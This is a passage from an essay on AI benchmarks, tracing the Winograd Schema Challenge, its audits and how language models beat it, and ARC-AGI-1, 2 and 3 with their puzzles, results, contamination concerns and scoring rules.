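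It is harder to decide who won the bet in spirit. Kapor's central argument has held up poorly. He expected a machine that learned from text to be helpless when a judge asked what it is like to be human. In San Diego, such questions were among the least effective that interrogators tried, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Tacit knowledge turned out to leave a large trace in text, at least enough for a fifteen-minute conversation. Kurzweil was wrong that such machines would come from scanning brains, but his bet did not depend on how they were built.

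Kurzweil's claim that tricks would not be enough to pass the test is also in doubt. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks alone can't explain their result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But their interrogators mostly made small talk, only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and the most common reasons for a verdict concerned style. A machine might therefore win on style alone. Even after a full pass, a skeptic could pay up and still deny that the machine has human-level intelligence. An optimist who loses in 2029 could say the machine failed because it knew too much.

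Many researchers have lost interest in the contest for such reasons. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* by Hernández-Orallo, Collins and colleagues. Instead of asking whether a system can pass for human, they would ask whether it suits its role, empowers the people who work with it and benefits society. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected years earlier that the test rewards deception and wanted to replace the conversation with multiple-choice questions.

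## The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque wanted questions that any adult could answer at once and that a machine could not dodge. He proposed a format in 2011, and *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, developed it. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language understanding contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on knowing why a council would refuse a permit.

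A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The most famous one is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", with "small" as the alternative to "big". The testers show a system one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the system has to say which of two nouns the pronoun refers to.

The pairing prevents a program from beating chance with a rule that ignores the changed word. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" to both versions of the trophy sentence, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Any such rule gives the same answer to both versions, and because the correct answers differ, it gets exactly one of them right. Its expected score is therefore 50%.

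A program could still exploit the changed word, so the designers added two more rules. One excludes sentences that a program could solve from selectional restrictions, or limits on what a word can sensibly describe. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant," with "carcinogenic" as the alternative ending, breaks this rule because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. The other rule excludes sentences that a program could solve from word frequency. If a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can guess the answer from how often "racecar" and "fast" occur together, so the designers replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a schema "Google-proof" if no obvious statistic from a large body of text would solve it.

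The answer also had to be obvious to people, and few sentences met all these conditions. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. In one failed attempt, Tom's books were full of mistakes and some of "them" were quite "foolish" or, in the other version, "worthless". Davis and his colleagues dropped it because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The public collection grew to 285 sentences, and researchers usually report scores on the first 273.

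### What a pass was supposed to show

Levesque and his co-authors considered claiming that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would almost certainly be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They thought it best to make a weaker claim, that such a system would be "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". They also believed that to pass, a system would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else, probably written out in a formal language. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it", though they thought a system using statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test.

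Several researchers warned the designers that a system might pass without any such knowledge. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would use "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to solve it without addressing the problem of understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands. That April, the language-processing researcher Eduard Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. In 2013 Charles Ortiz, who helped develop the challenge, and others suggested that systems should have to explain their answers. In 2015 Dan Weld argued that researchers would find a way to game any test this narrow.

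At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier raised a warning by asking whether passing the challenge would be enough to convince its designers that a system was intelligent. A written answer would have recorded, before anyone had a result to explain, how much the designers thought a pass would prove.

### The 2016 contest

Nuance, a speech-software company, offered $25,000 for a system that came close to human accuracy. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) puts human accuracy at 92% to 96%. The contest took place in 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Good schemas were scarce, so the organizers began with a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, of a kind they collected mainly from published writing. In an example from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own.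 The last words show that "she" is Mrs. March. Such problems have no twin, so they offer less protection against fixed rules.

Six systems entered, and the best, by Quan Liu and colleagues, scored 58%. Most of the others contained hand-coded knowledge that covered only the examples the organizers had published, and they did no better than chance on new problems. No system got as far as the schemas. According to Commonsense Reasoning, the website that carried the announcement, the organizers offered the contest again in 2018, but Nuance later stopped sponsoring it. Davis never published the 60 new schemas he had written for the competition.

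The designers' favored approach did poorly for a reason they had partly foreseen. Kocijan and colleagues describe a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of the schemas when people processed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. It solved fewer than half when software processed the sentences. The program could reason well enough, but nobody knew how to supply it with the relevant knowledge automatically.

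### How language models reached 90%

Language models took another route. A model of this kind assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a tester can turn a schema into a comparison between two texts. One version of the trophy sentence ends "because the trophy is too big" and the other "because the suitcase is too big". The tester looks at the words after the inserted noun and adds up the logarithms of their probabilities:

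score(noun) = Σ log P(word | all the words before it, with the noun in place of the pronoun)

The noun with the higher score is the model's answer. If the model gives "big" a probability of 6% after "the trophy is too" and 3% after "the suitcase is too", its answer is the trophy. The sum leaves out the noun's own probability because including it would give the more common noun an advantage. In 2018, Trinh and Le's language models answered 63.7% of the schemas correctly without any training on schemas.

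The next gains came mainly from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences. They used BERT, a Google model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and fine-tuned it on artificial pronoun problems and an easier set of schemas. Another team had scored 60.3% using BERT without this fine-tuning. That November, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90.1% with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on about 41,000 new problems in the style of the schemas. Hovy had been right about the graduate student, although Kocijan's system was still well short of human accuracy.

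Even 90.1% would have fallen just short of the bar for the prize. The test was also easier than the one proposed in 2012, because the proposal called for a hidden collection and these 273 sentences had been on the web for years. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.2% of them appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Memorization probably explains only a small part of the result, though, since Sakaguchi's model also scored 85.6% on WNLI, a related benchmark whose test items came from previously unreleased schemas.

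### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that models were exploiting patterns in the old schemas that people overlook, so they did not conclude that their own model had common sense. They built WinoGrande to avoid such patterns. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write 77,000 questions in pairs. Other workers checked the questions, and about 53,000 passed.

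The researchers then filtered the questions with an algorithm called AfLite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, discarded those, and used the model to convert each remaining question into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, to predict the answers from the numbers alone. If at least 75% of the classifiers that hadn't trained on a question answered it correctly, the question probably contained a shortcut. AfLite removed up to 500 of the easiest such questions and repeated the process with new classifiers until a round removed fewer than 500, which left 12,282 questions.

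The filter removed a pair of sentences about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting, or dull. A program can solve both versions by matching "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored". The filter kept a pair in which Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time, or more, to get ready for school. People answered 94% of the filtered questions correctly. The best model scored 79.1% after training on all the available examples, but only 59.4% after training on 800 of them.

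The larger collection was less carefully made than the original. Kocijan and colleagues found that AfLite often removed only one of a pair of twins, leaving 56% of the filtered questions without the partner that protects against answering by a fixed rule. Some questions could be solved by association, such as one asking whether a patient with bipolar disorder or one with anxiety had terrible nerves. Another gave away its answer by explaining that square tablecloths could not cover round tables because the blank "were square". Gevers and colleagues later removed 82 of the 1,267 validation questions as invalid.

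WinoGrande, on which people score 94%, remained difficult for AI systems for about two years. A fine-tuned system called UNICORN reached 91.3% in 2021, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. Because these scores are near the human level and a fair number of the questions are faulty, the test has little room left to measure further progress.

### What the audits found

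In 2018 Trichelair and colleagues found that a program could solve 37 of the original 273 sentences, or 13.6%, by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more than repairing trees. These sentences were a flaw in a collection meant to be Google-proof, but they made hardly any difference to the scores. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues retested a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which scored 89.7% on the full set and 89.5% without the associative sentences.

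Elazar and colleagues offered three explanations for the apparent progress: lenient scoring, clues left in the sentences, and knowledge that leaked in from large training sets. Their main results, in percentages, were as follows.

| | Original set: single sentences | Original set: both twins right | WinoGrande: single sentences | WinoGrande: both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
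| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, full sentences | 89.7 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| Same model, both nouns deleted | 60.7 | 40.4 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Same model, only the part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 | 53.1 | 22.3 |
| RoBERTa without fine-tuning | 73.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 12.5 |
| ALBERT without fine-tuning | 78.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 20.8 |

To test whether ordinary scoring was too lenient, they gave credit only when a model got both twins right. The fine-tuned model's score on the original set fell from 89.71% to 79.41%. These figures imply that it got 28 of 272 sentences wrong, each in a different pair. In each of those pairs, it chose the same noun for both twins and got half credit under ordinary scoring. That half credit inflated its score, but it still solved 108 of the 136 pairs, when guessing would have solved about 34.

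Researchers looked for leftover clues by deleting so much of each sentence that no person could answer properly. The model might be given only "because it is too large" and have to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. Guessing would score 50%, but the model scored 60.7% or 64.9% on the original set, depending on what they had deleted. It even got the shortened trophy example right, perhaps because the full sentence is common on the web. The model's scores on WinoGrande were much closer to chance, so AfLite seems to have removed many of the clues.

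The third explanation concerns what fine-tuning teaches. Elazar and colleagues argued that a training set should teach a model the format of the task and little else, because there are far too many commonsense facts to cover with examples. A model might learn from a WinoGrande question that steel is hard and use this in the original schema about a ball crashing through a table, but it would still have learned nothing about styrofoam. To measure what models knew before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the changed word, and compared the probabilities of the two possible words, such as "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, every model they tried solved fewer pairs than guessing would.

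Their conclusion that the models performed randomly holds only for WinoGrande. On the original set, RoBERTa and ALBERT solved 47.8% and 57.6% of the pairs without fine-tuning, far above the 25% expected from chance. Removing the associative sentences lowered these figures only slightly. The researchers preferred WinoGrande because it contained fewer clues. However, AfLite had used RoBERTa to decide which questions to remove, so questions that suited RoBERTa and similar models were less likely to remain. This filtering partly explains the models' low scores on WinoGrande.

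The results of GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2020, count against the third explanation. Without fine-tuning, it scored 88.3% on the original set and 77.7% on WinoGrande. The score on the original set may be inflated, because GPT-3's training data included some of those sentences. But the WinoGrande score is almost as high as Sakaguchi's 79.1%, which required training on about 41,000 examples.

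In a more recent audit, Gevers and colleagues rewrote each WinoGrande validation question so that the blank came at the end, and every model they tested did worse. The score of Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and on a sample of 100 original schemas it fell from 88% to 66%. They found little sign that memorization explained the drop on WinoGrande, which also appeared in models whose training data contained none of the validation questions.

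They take the drop as a sign that the models relied on quirks of the original sentences. They may be right, but rewriting the sentences also changed how they scored the models. With the blank at the end, they had to compare the probabilities of the two nouns themselves, which can favor a common or short noun. They also tested only older open models, the newest from 2024, and no reasoning models. The result is a good reason to distrust the exact scores of that period, but it is weak evidence about current systems.

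### The designers' verdict

Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote the 2012 proposal, assessed the challenge in the 2022 paper with Kocijan, Gary Marcus and Thomas Lukasiewicz. They had wanted a test that was clearly about common sense and easy for people, that was easy to evaluate, and that adequately measured commonsense reasoning. They judged that the challenge had met the first two aims but failed the third. They also wrote that Hofstadter and the other critics had been right.

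Kocijan and colleagues drew four lessons. One was to be careful with proxies, which are an "invitation to disappointment" when the gap between the test and its target is large. They had assumed that a machine able to solve the schemas would have common sense and would act intelligently, and neither assumption held. Another lesson was not to assume that a machine must do a task the way people do. They had thought that resolving these pronouns required commonsense knowledge because people seem to use it, which they now called a mistake.

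They also advised that a test set should cover the full range of the ability it is meant to measure. The schemas barely touched on what people believe about each other's beliefs and left out ethics. This gap may not have mattered much in practice, since the paper grants that language models would probably have solved schemas on those subjects too.

The fourth lesson was that tests that are easy to mark are often not definitive. The designers had rejected Ortiz's idea of asking for explanations because they had no clear way to grade them. They wrote that requiring explanations might have delayed the challenge's defeat, but that their paper would then probably have been about the difficulty of grading. Anyone could mark the challenge's answers, but according to the paper, it was hard to decide whether a sentence was really Google-proof.

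### Had the models gained common sense?

On a less flattering reading, this history looks like a clear case of the AI effect. The designers said that a system would need common sense to pass, and after systems passed, they concluded in 2022 that the test had not required it. *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Browning and LeCun, 2023) describes the original position as the claim that only a system capable of "thinking in the full-bodied sense" could pass.

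The designers had not quite claimed this. They described the strong claim and then stepped back from it. Their weaker claim, that answering correctly is behavior that shows thinking in people, survived only because it left open what the same behavior shows in a machine. They also made a more substantial prediction, that a passing system would need commonsense knowledge. They later acknowledged that they had changed their minds about this and explained why.

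A high score on the schemas is consistent with either explanation, so whether they were right to change their minds depends on what else the models could do. They had a good case for the models of 2019. Sakaguchi's system scored 20 points lower on WinoGrande when trained on fewer examples, and a similar model beat chance on sentences with the essential parts missing. Models that chose the right noun generally failed to identify the correct explanation for the choice. The case was weaker for GPT-3. The 2022 paper concedes that Elazar's analysis does not cover the later successes of models without supervised training, and relies instead on examples of language models giving nonsensical answers elsewhere.

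Such examples are now much rarer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that most people find easy but that at least one of several recent models had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people got 90.8% on the 136 base questions from which the rest were made, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people could answer.

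The researchers also applied a much stricter version of Elazar's paired scoring. Each question has three close variants, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models averaged 85.8%. A model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes at random would score only about 61%, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, such as miscounting the coffee mugs without steam. Only 16 of the 544 questions are labeled as commonsense and physical reasoning, so the benchmark tests what Levesque had in mind only indirectly. But a model with no common sense could hardly do so well on the rest, which include questions about cause and effect, implied meaning and where objects end up after being moved.

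The designers were therefore right that the 2019 scores did not establish common sense, and Hofstadter was right that engineers would beat the schemas without first solving the problem of understanding. Models may still have acquired a good deal of common sense since then, at least in text. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues wrote that learning to resolve the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward the larger problem. They suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now routinely do both, largely because developers extended the method that had beaten the schemas.

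## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought that training ever larger models on ever more data could never produce general intelligence. He gave his reasons in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published the year before OpenAI released GPT-3. With the paper he released a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. He later renamed it ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence, and it became ARC-AGI-1 when ARC-AGI-2 came out.

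### Skill and intelligence

Chollet complained that developers can "buy" a high score on most AI tests by writing their own knowledge into a program or adding training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples it would play well, but it would be no better prepared for a different game. His real-life example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When the public got to play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

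He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

This definition gave Chollet a reply to people who complain about the AI effect. A person has to use general abilities to learn chess, but a chess computer is the product of its engineers' general abilities. He concluded that no single skill can demonstrate a machine's intelligence, unless that skill is learning a broad range of new tasks.

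François Chollet wanted ARC to be a test that nobody could practice for. He wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to make headway on it. He thought a program that solved ARC as well as people do could learn from a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence, though he called this highly speculative. He also admitted that the puzzles might have unintelligent shortcuts, and that nobody had checked whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else.

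By June 2024, Chollet's main target was language models. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model is a vast memory of small programs. It can retrieve and apply the right program, but it can't write a new one for a problem unlike those it was trained on. Training on more text adds programs, which makes the model more useful but, in his view, no more intelligent. On this view, a model that doesn't change after training should keep failing at really new puzzles, even simple ones.

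### The puzzles

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically two to five, each grid having at most 30 rows and 30 columns. In every pair, the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, choosing the output grid's size and filling in every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but test-takers get two attempts (originally three).

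Here is a small invented puzzle. ARC's files store colors as digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red. The slashes here separate the rows of each grid.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 200 / 001 / 000 | 000 / 001 / 200 |
| Second example | 020 / 000 / 110 | 000 / 020 / 110 |
| Test | 202 / 000 / 001 | ? |

In the first example, the red cell drops from the top row to the bottom one, while the blue cell stays where it is. In the second, the red cell stops in the middle row, on top of a blue one, so the rule can't be that red cells always move to the bottom row. In both examples, red cells fall until they reach the bottom row or land on a blue cell, so the answer is 000 / 002 / 201.

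Solving such puzzles takes only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry, which children have by about the age of four. Patel objected that people bring more than this. For example, some ARC puzzles have lines that bounce, and people have seen balls bounce off walls in arcade games. Chollet counted bouncing as core knowledge too, so the boundary between core knowledge and practice is not sharp.

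ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles, of which 800 are public: 400 for training and 400 for developers to test their own systems on. Another 100 form a private test set, which contest entries attempt on a computer without internet access. Companies don't hand over their commercial models, so the organizers send those models the remaining 100 puzzles over the internet. They call this set semi-private because a company could in principle keep a copy. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

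### Program search and test-time training

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by program search. In program search, a programmer writes a library of simple grid operations, such as cropping, rotating or letting objects fall, and the computer tries combinations of them on the example inputs. When a combination reproduces every example output, the computer runs it on the test input.

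Program search needs very few examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length. Chollet told Patel that entrants typically used a set of 100 to 200 operations. With 150 operations, there are about 3.4 million possible three-step programs and 76 billion five-step ones.

No deep-learning entry scored above 1% in 2020, and GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles. By early 2024 the best score had risen only to 33%, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) took in *ARC Prize 2024* as evidence that progress toward general intelligence had stalled. But they also found that nearly half the test was open to brute force, a serious flaw. The 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all by some form of program search.

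In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, which offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. It drew 1,430 teams. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but declined to publish its code, so first place went to the ARChitects with 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training.

An entry of this kind starts with a language model already fine-tuned on many ARC-like puzzles. For each new puzzle, the program makes extra versions of the examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colors. It trains a temporary copy of the model on them, and this copy predicts the answer. The program then starts the next puzzle from the original model. Chollet and colleagues wrote that no model predicting the answer without such adaptation had scored above 11%. Their own leaderboard listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14%, but the gap between models with and without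 adaptation was still large.

Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model fix the most promising ones that failed. This method solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles. The organizers estimated that a similar system could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle. They concluded that a score means little unless the tester also reports how much computing it took.

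### The o3 result

In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet whether the biggest model a year later would solve ARC. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80%" by then. If one did, he would want to know how. He would consider it cheating to train on millions of similar puzzles, but would let a model write and run code. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to a truly novel task. He answered "Quite possibly, yes" when asked whether a model scoring 80% within a year would mean that AI was on track for general intelligence.

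Patel told Chollet that optimists planned to have models reason at length and to reward the chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. They thought this would be relatively straightforward. Chollet replied that this was "the very hard and unobvious part". Knoop expected ARC to take years to solve.

Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). o3 is a reasoning model, so before answering it can propose a rule, check it against the examples, drop it and try another. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran it six times on each puzzle at the lower computing setting and 1,024 times at the higher one. ARC Prize's figures imply that each run averaged about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at both settings, so the extra computing went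 into more attempts rather than longer ones.

The result had two obvious weaknesses. First, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published the set partly so that developers could teach a system the format. He had called training on millions of puzzles cheating, but 300 is far fewer. Still, OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, but it was a different model and probably used much less computing, so its lower score doesn't show how much the training had helped.

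The other weakness was cost. OpenAI had set no price for this version of o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost and has revised its estimate several times. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted the first published figure for the 400 public puzzles at the lower setting, which was $6,677, or about $17 each. For the semi-private puzzles, ARC Prize now gives $26 each at the lower setting and $4,560 each at the higher one. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle. o3 was therefore an uneconomical way to solve the puzzles, but its cost was a poor reason to doubt that it could solve them. Chollet expected the cost to fall quickly.

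### Chollet's forecast and his diagnosis

Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He also thought it supported his view. He argued that more computing power would not have got GPT-4 to such a score, because GPT-4 could only fetch programs from memory. He thought o3 was instead searching for a new program, made up of English sentences, for each puzzle.

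He had a good case about models that answer immediately. GPT-4o scored 5%, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest models of that kind still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. He had also made the argument beforehand, telling Patel in June that language models lacked the ability to adapt to each new task.

Chollet's forecast did much worse. A language model passed 80% in half the time he had allowed, using the approach that Patel's optimists had described. OpenAI did what he had called very hard at most a few months after he said so. He had also expected the solution to be mainly a search through formal programs, with neural networks supplying the intuition. He acknowledged that o3's chains of thought differ from such programs, because a computer can't run them to check whether they work. He described o3 as program search, but this was partly a guess, since he didn't know how OpenAI had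 built it. If any long piece of reasoning counts as program search, no reasoning model's success could be evidence against his view.

Chollet denied that o3 was a general intelligence, pointing out that it still failed some very easy puzzles. This was consistent with what he had told Patel, that a legitimate solution would probably be a huge milestone but not general intelligence. He proposed a new criterion, that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion is harder to game than any fixed test, but it leaves the dispute unsettled for as long as someone can think of another such task.

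### ARC-AGI-2

The successor test came out in March 2025. Its designers had started work on it in late 2021, and Chollet had already mentioned it to Patel, so it was not a hasty response to o3. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists the flaws in the old test that the new one was meant to fix. The old test was open to brute force, and it used the same 100 private puzzles in every contest. Entrants had received about 10,000 scores on those puzzles, and each score revealed a little about the answers. The new test has 120 private and 120 semi-private puzzles, and the contest's public leaderboard uses only the semi-private ones.

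ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and the color of their outlines determines which side. In another, rectangles with different numbers of holes form a key, and each rectangle shows which color to give the shapes with the same number of holes. The designers thought such combinations would defeat blind search and be hard for reasoning models.

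The organizers tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved, so they can say that people solve 100% of the test, although individuals do less well. Across all the attempts, people got 66% of the test grids right, spending a little over two minutes on a typical one. Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that a smart person would score over 95% and that o3 might score under 30%. He was right about o3, at least in its released version. The following scores, in percent, come from the organizers' tests.

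| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest | 17.0 | 1.6 |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 56.0 | 2.5 |
| o3, released version, April 2025 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 |

The 2025 contest again offered a grand prize for reaching 85%, and again nobody won it. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, came first with 24.03% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The team used a large supply of artificial puzzles and test-time training on a small model, at a cost of about 20 cents a puzzle.

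Commercial models were ahead by then. In December 2025, ARC Prize had Claude Opus 4.5 in the lead with 37.6%, at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq did better by building a harness around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The harness asks the model for a solution, then repeatedly gives it feedback and asks for an improvement. This raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that specialized systems like this had turned a test of abstraction into an optimization problem.

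That description fits Poetiq's harness better than the general-purpose models that followed. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Fable 5 passed 89% in June 2026, and by late November six newer entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had passed 93%. ARC-AGI-1 was saturated by then, with ten entries tied for the top score.

### The color code

The designers suspect that these scores partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. They give language models the grids as rows of digits, with a prompt that mentions neither ARC nor colors. Yet while solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC assigns those colors to 3 and 6, so the model had almost certainly learned the color code in training and recognized the format.

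*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit such familiarity. The developer has a model invent and solve puzzles in the ARC format, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so any private puzzle would resemble several the model had practiced on. The foundation believes something like this happened with the leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

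The color code is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material. This is not surprising, because the public puzzles had been on the website GitHub since 2019, and Chollet had told Patel that language models train on GitHub. The remark comes from a single model, and it doesn't show that any private puzzle leaked or that Google generated lookalikes. Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

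The theory of generated lookalikes is also plausible because contest entrants have used the technique openly, and by 2024 one public collection had 400,000 artificial puzzles. A tester could find out how much the leading models depend on this technique by writing puzzles with unfamiliar kinds of rules and seeing how far the models' scores fall. *PotARCin* (2026) instead tests whether a model that has solved a puzzle can reuse the puzzle's rule in closely related tasks.

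If the theory is right, the models are still solving puzzles they have never seen, not just reciting answers, but part of their skill comes from practice. Chollet warned in 2019 that developers could raise a system's skill this way. An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved and doesn't account for how much a system has practiced, so it could measure intelligence in his sense only as long as practice was impossible. His guidelines had advised against tasks for which developers can generate new data at will.

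Very small networks can also solve some of the puzzles without having general intelligence. CompressARC has 76,000 adjustable numbers, while a typical language model has billions. It starts each puzzle from random settings, trains on that puzzle's examples alone, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. By Chollet's definition this is impressively efficient learning, but the network can do nothing else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about the whole approach, that it may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. This worry matters less for a model like GPT-6.2, because people can judge its generality from everything else it does.

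The designers concluded that future private puzzles should differ in kind from the public examples, and they built ARC-AGI-3 as a set of interactive games.

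## ARC-AGI-3 and its fall within six months

The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 games on March 25, 2026. Unlike the older puzzles, whose examples contained everything a solver needed, the new games require players to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. By early September, a model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

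### The games

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and AI models are told only that they are playing a game and should win it. In one game, tu93, the player moves through something like a maze with guards and patrols, and has to learn by trial and error what the guards do.

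Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later ones combine it with others. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers set up a small game studio and let the games rely only on core knowledge, which ruled out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They wanted random play to succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts beyond the opening levels. To check that two games were really different, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

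Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and meant for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the contest. The designers deliberately made the private games different in kind from the public ones.

A game in ARC-AGI-3 counted as solvable by humans if at least two of about ten people finished every level the first time they saw it. The testers were members of the public who came to a center in San Francisco for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished.

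### The scoring formula

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. Thinking is free, however long it takes. For each level that the AI completes,

level score = [min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)]²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline, the median number among testers who completed that level. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The final result is the average over all the games.

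Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions, and an AI completes them in 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions.

| Level | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
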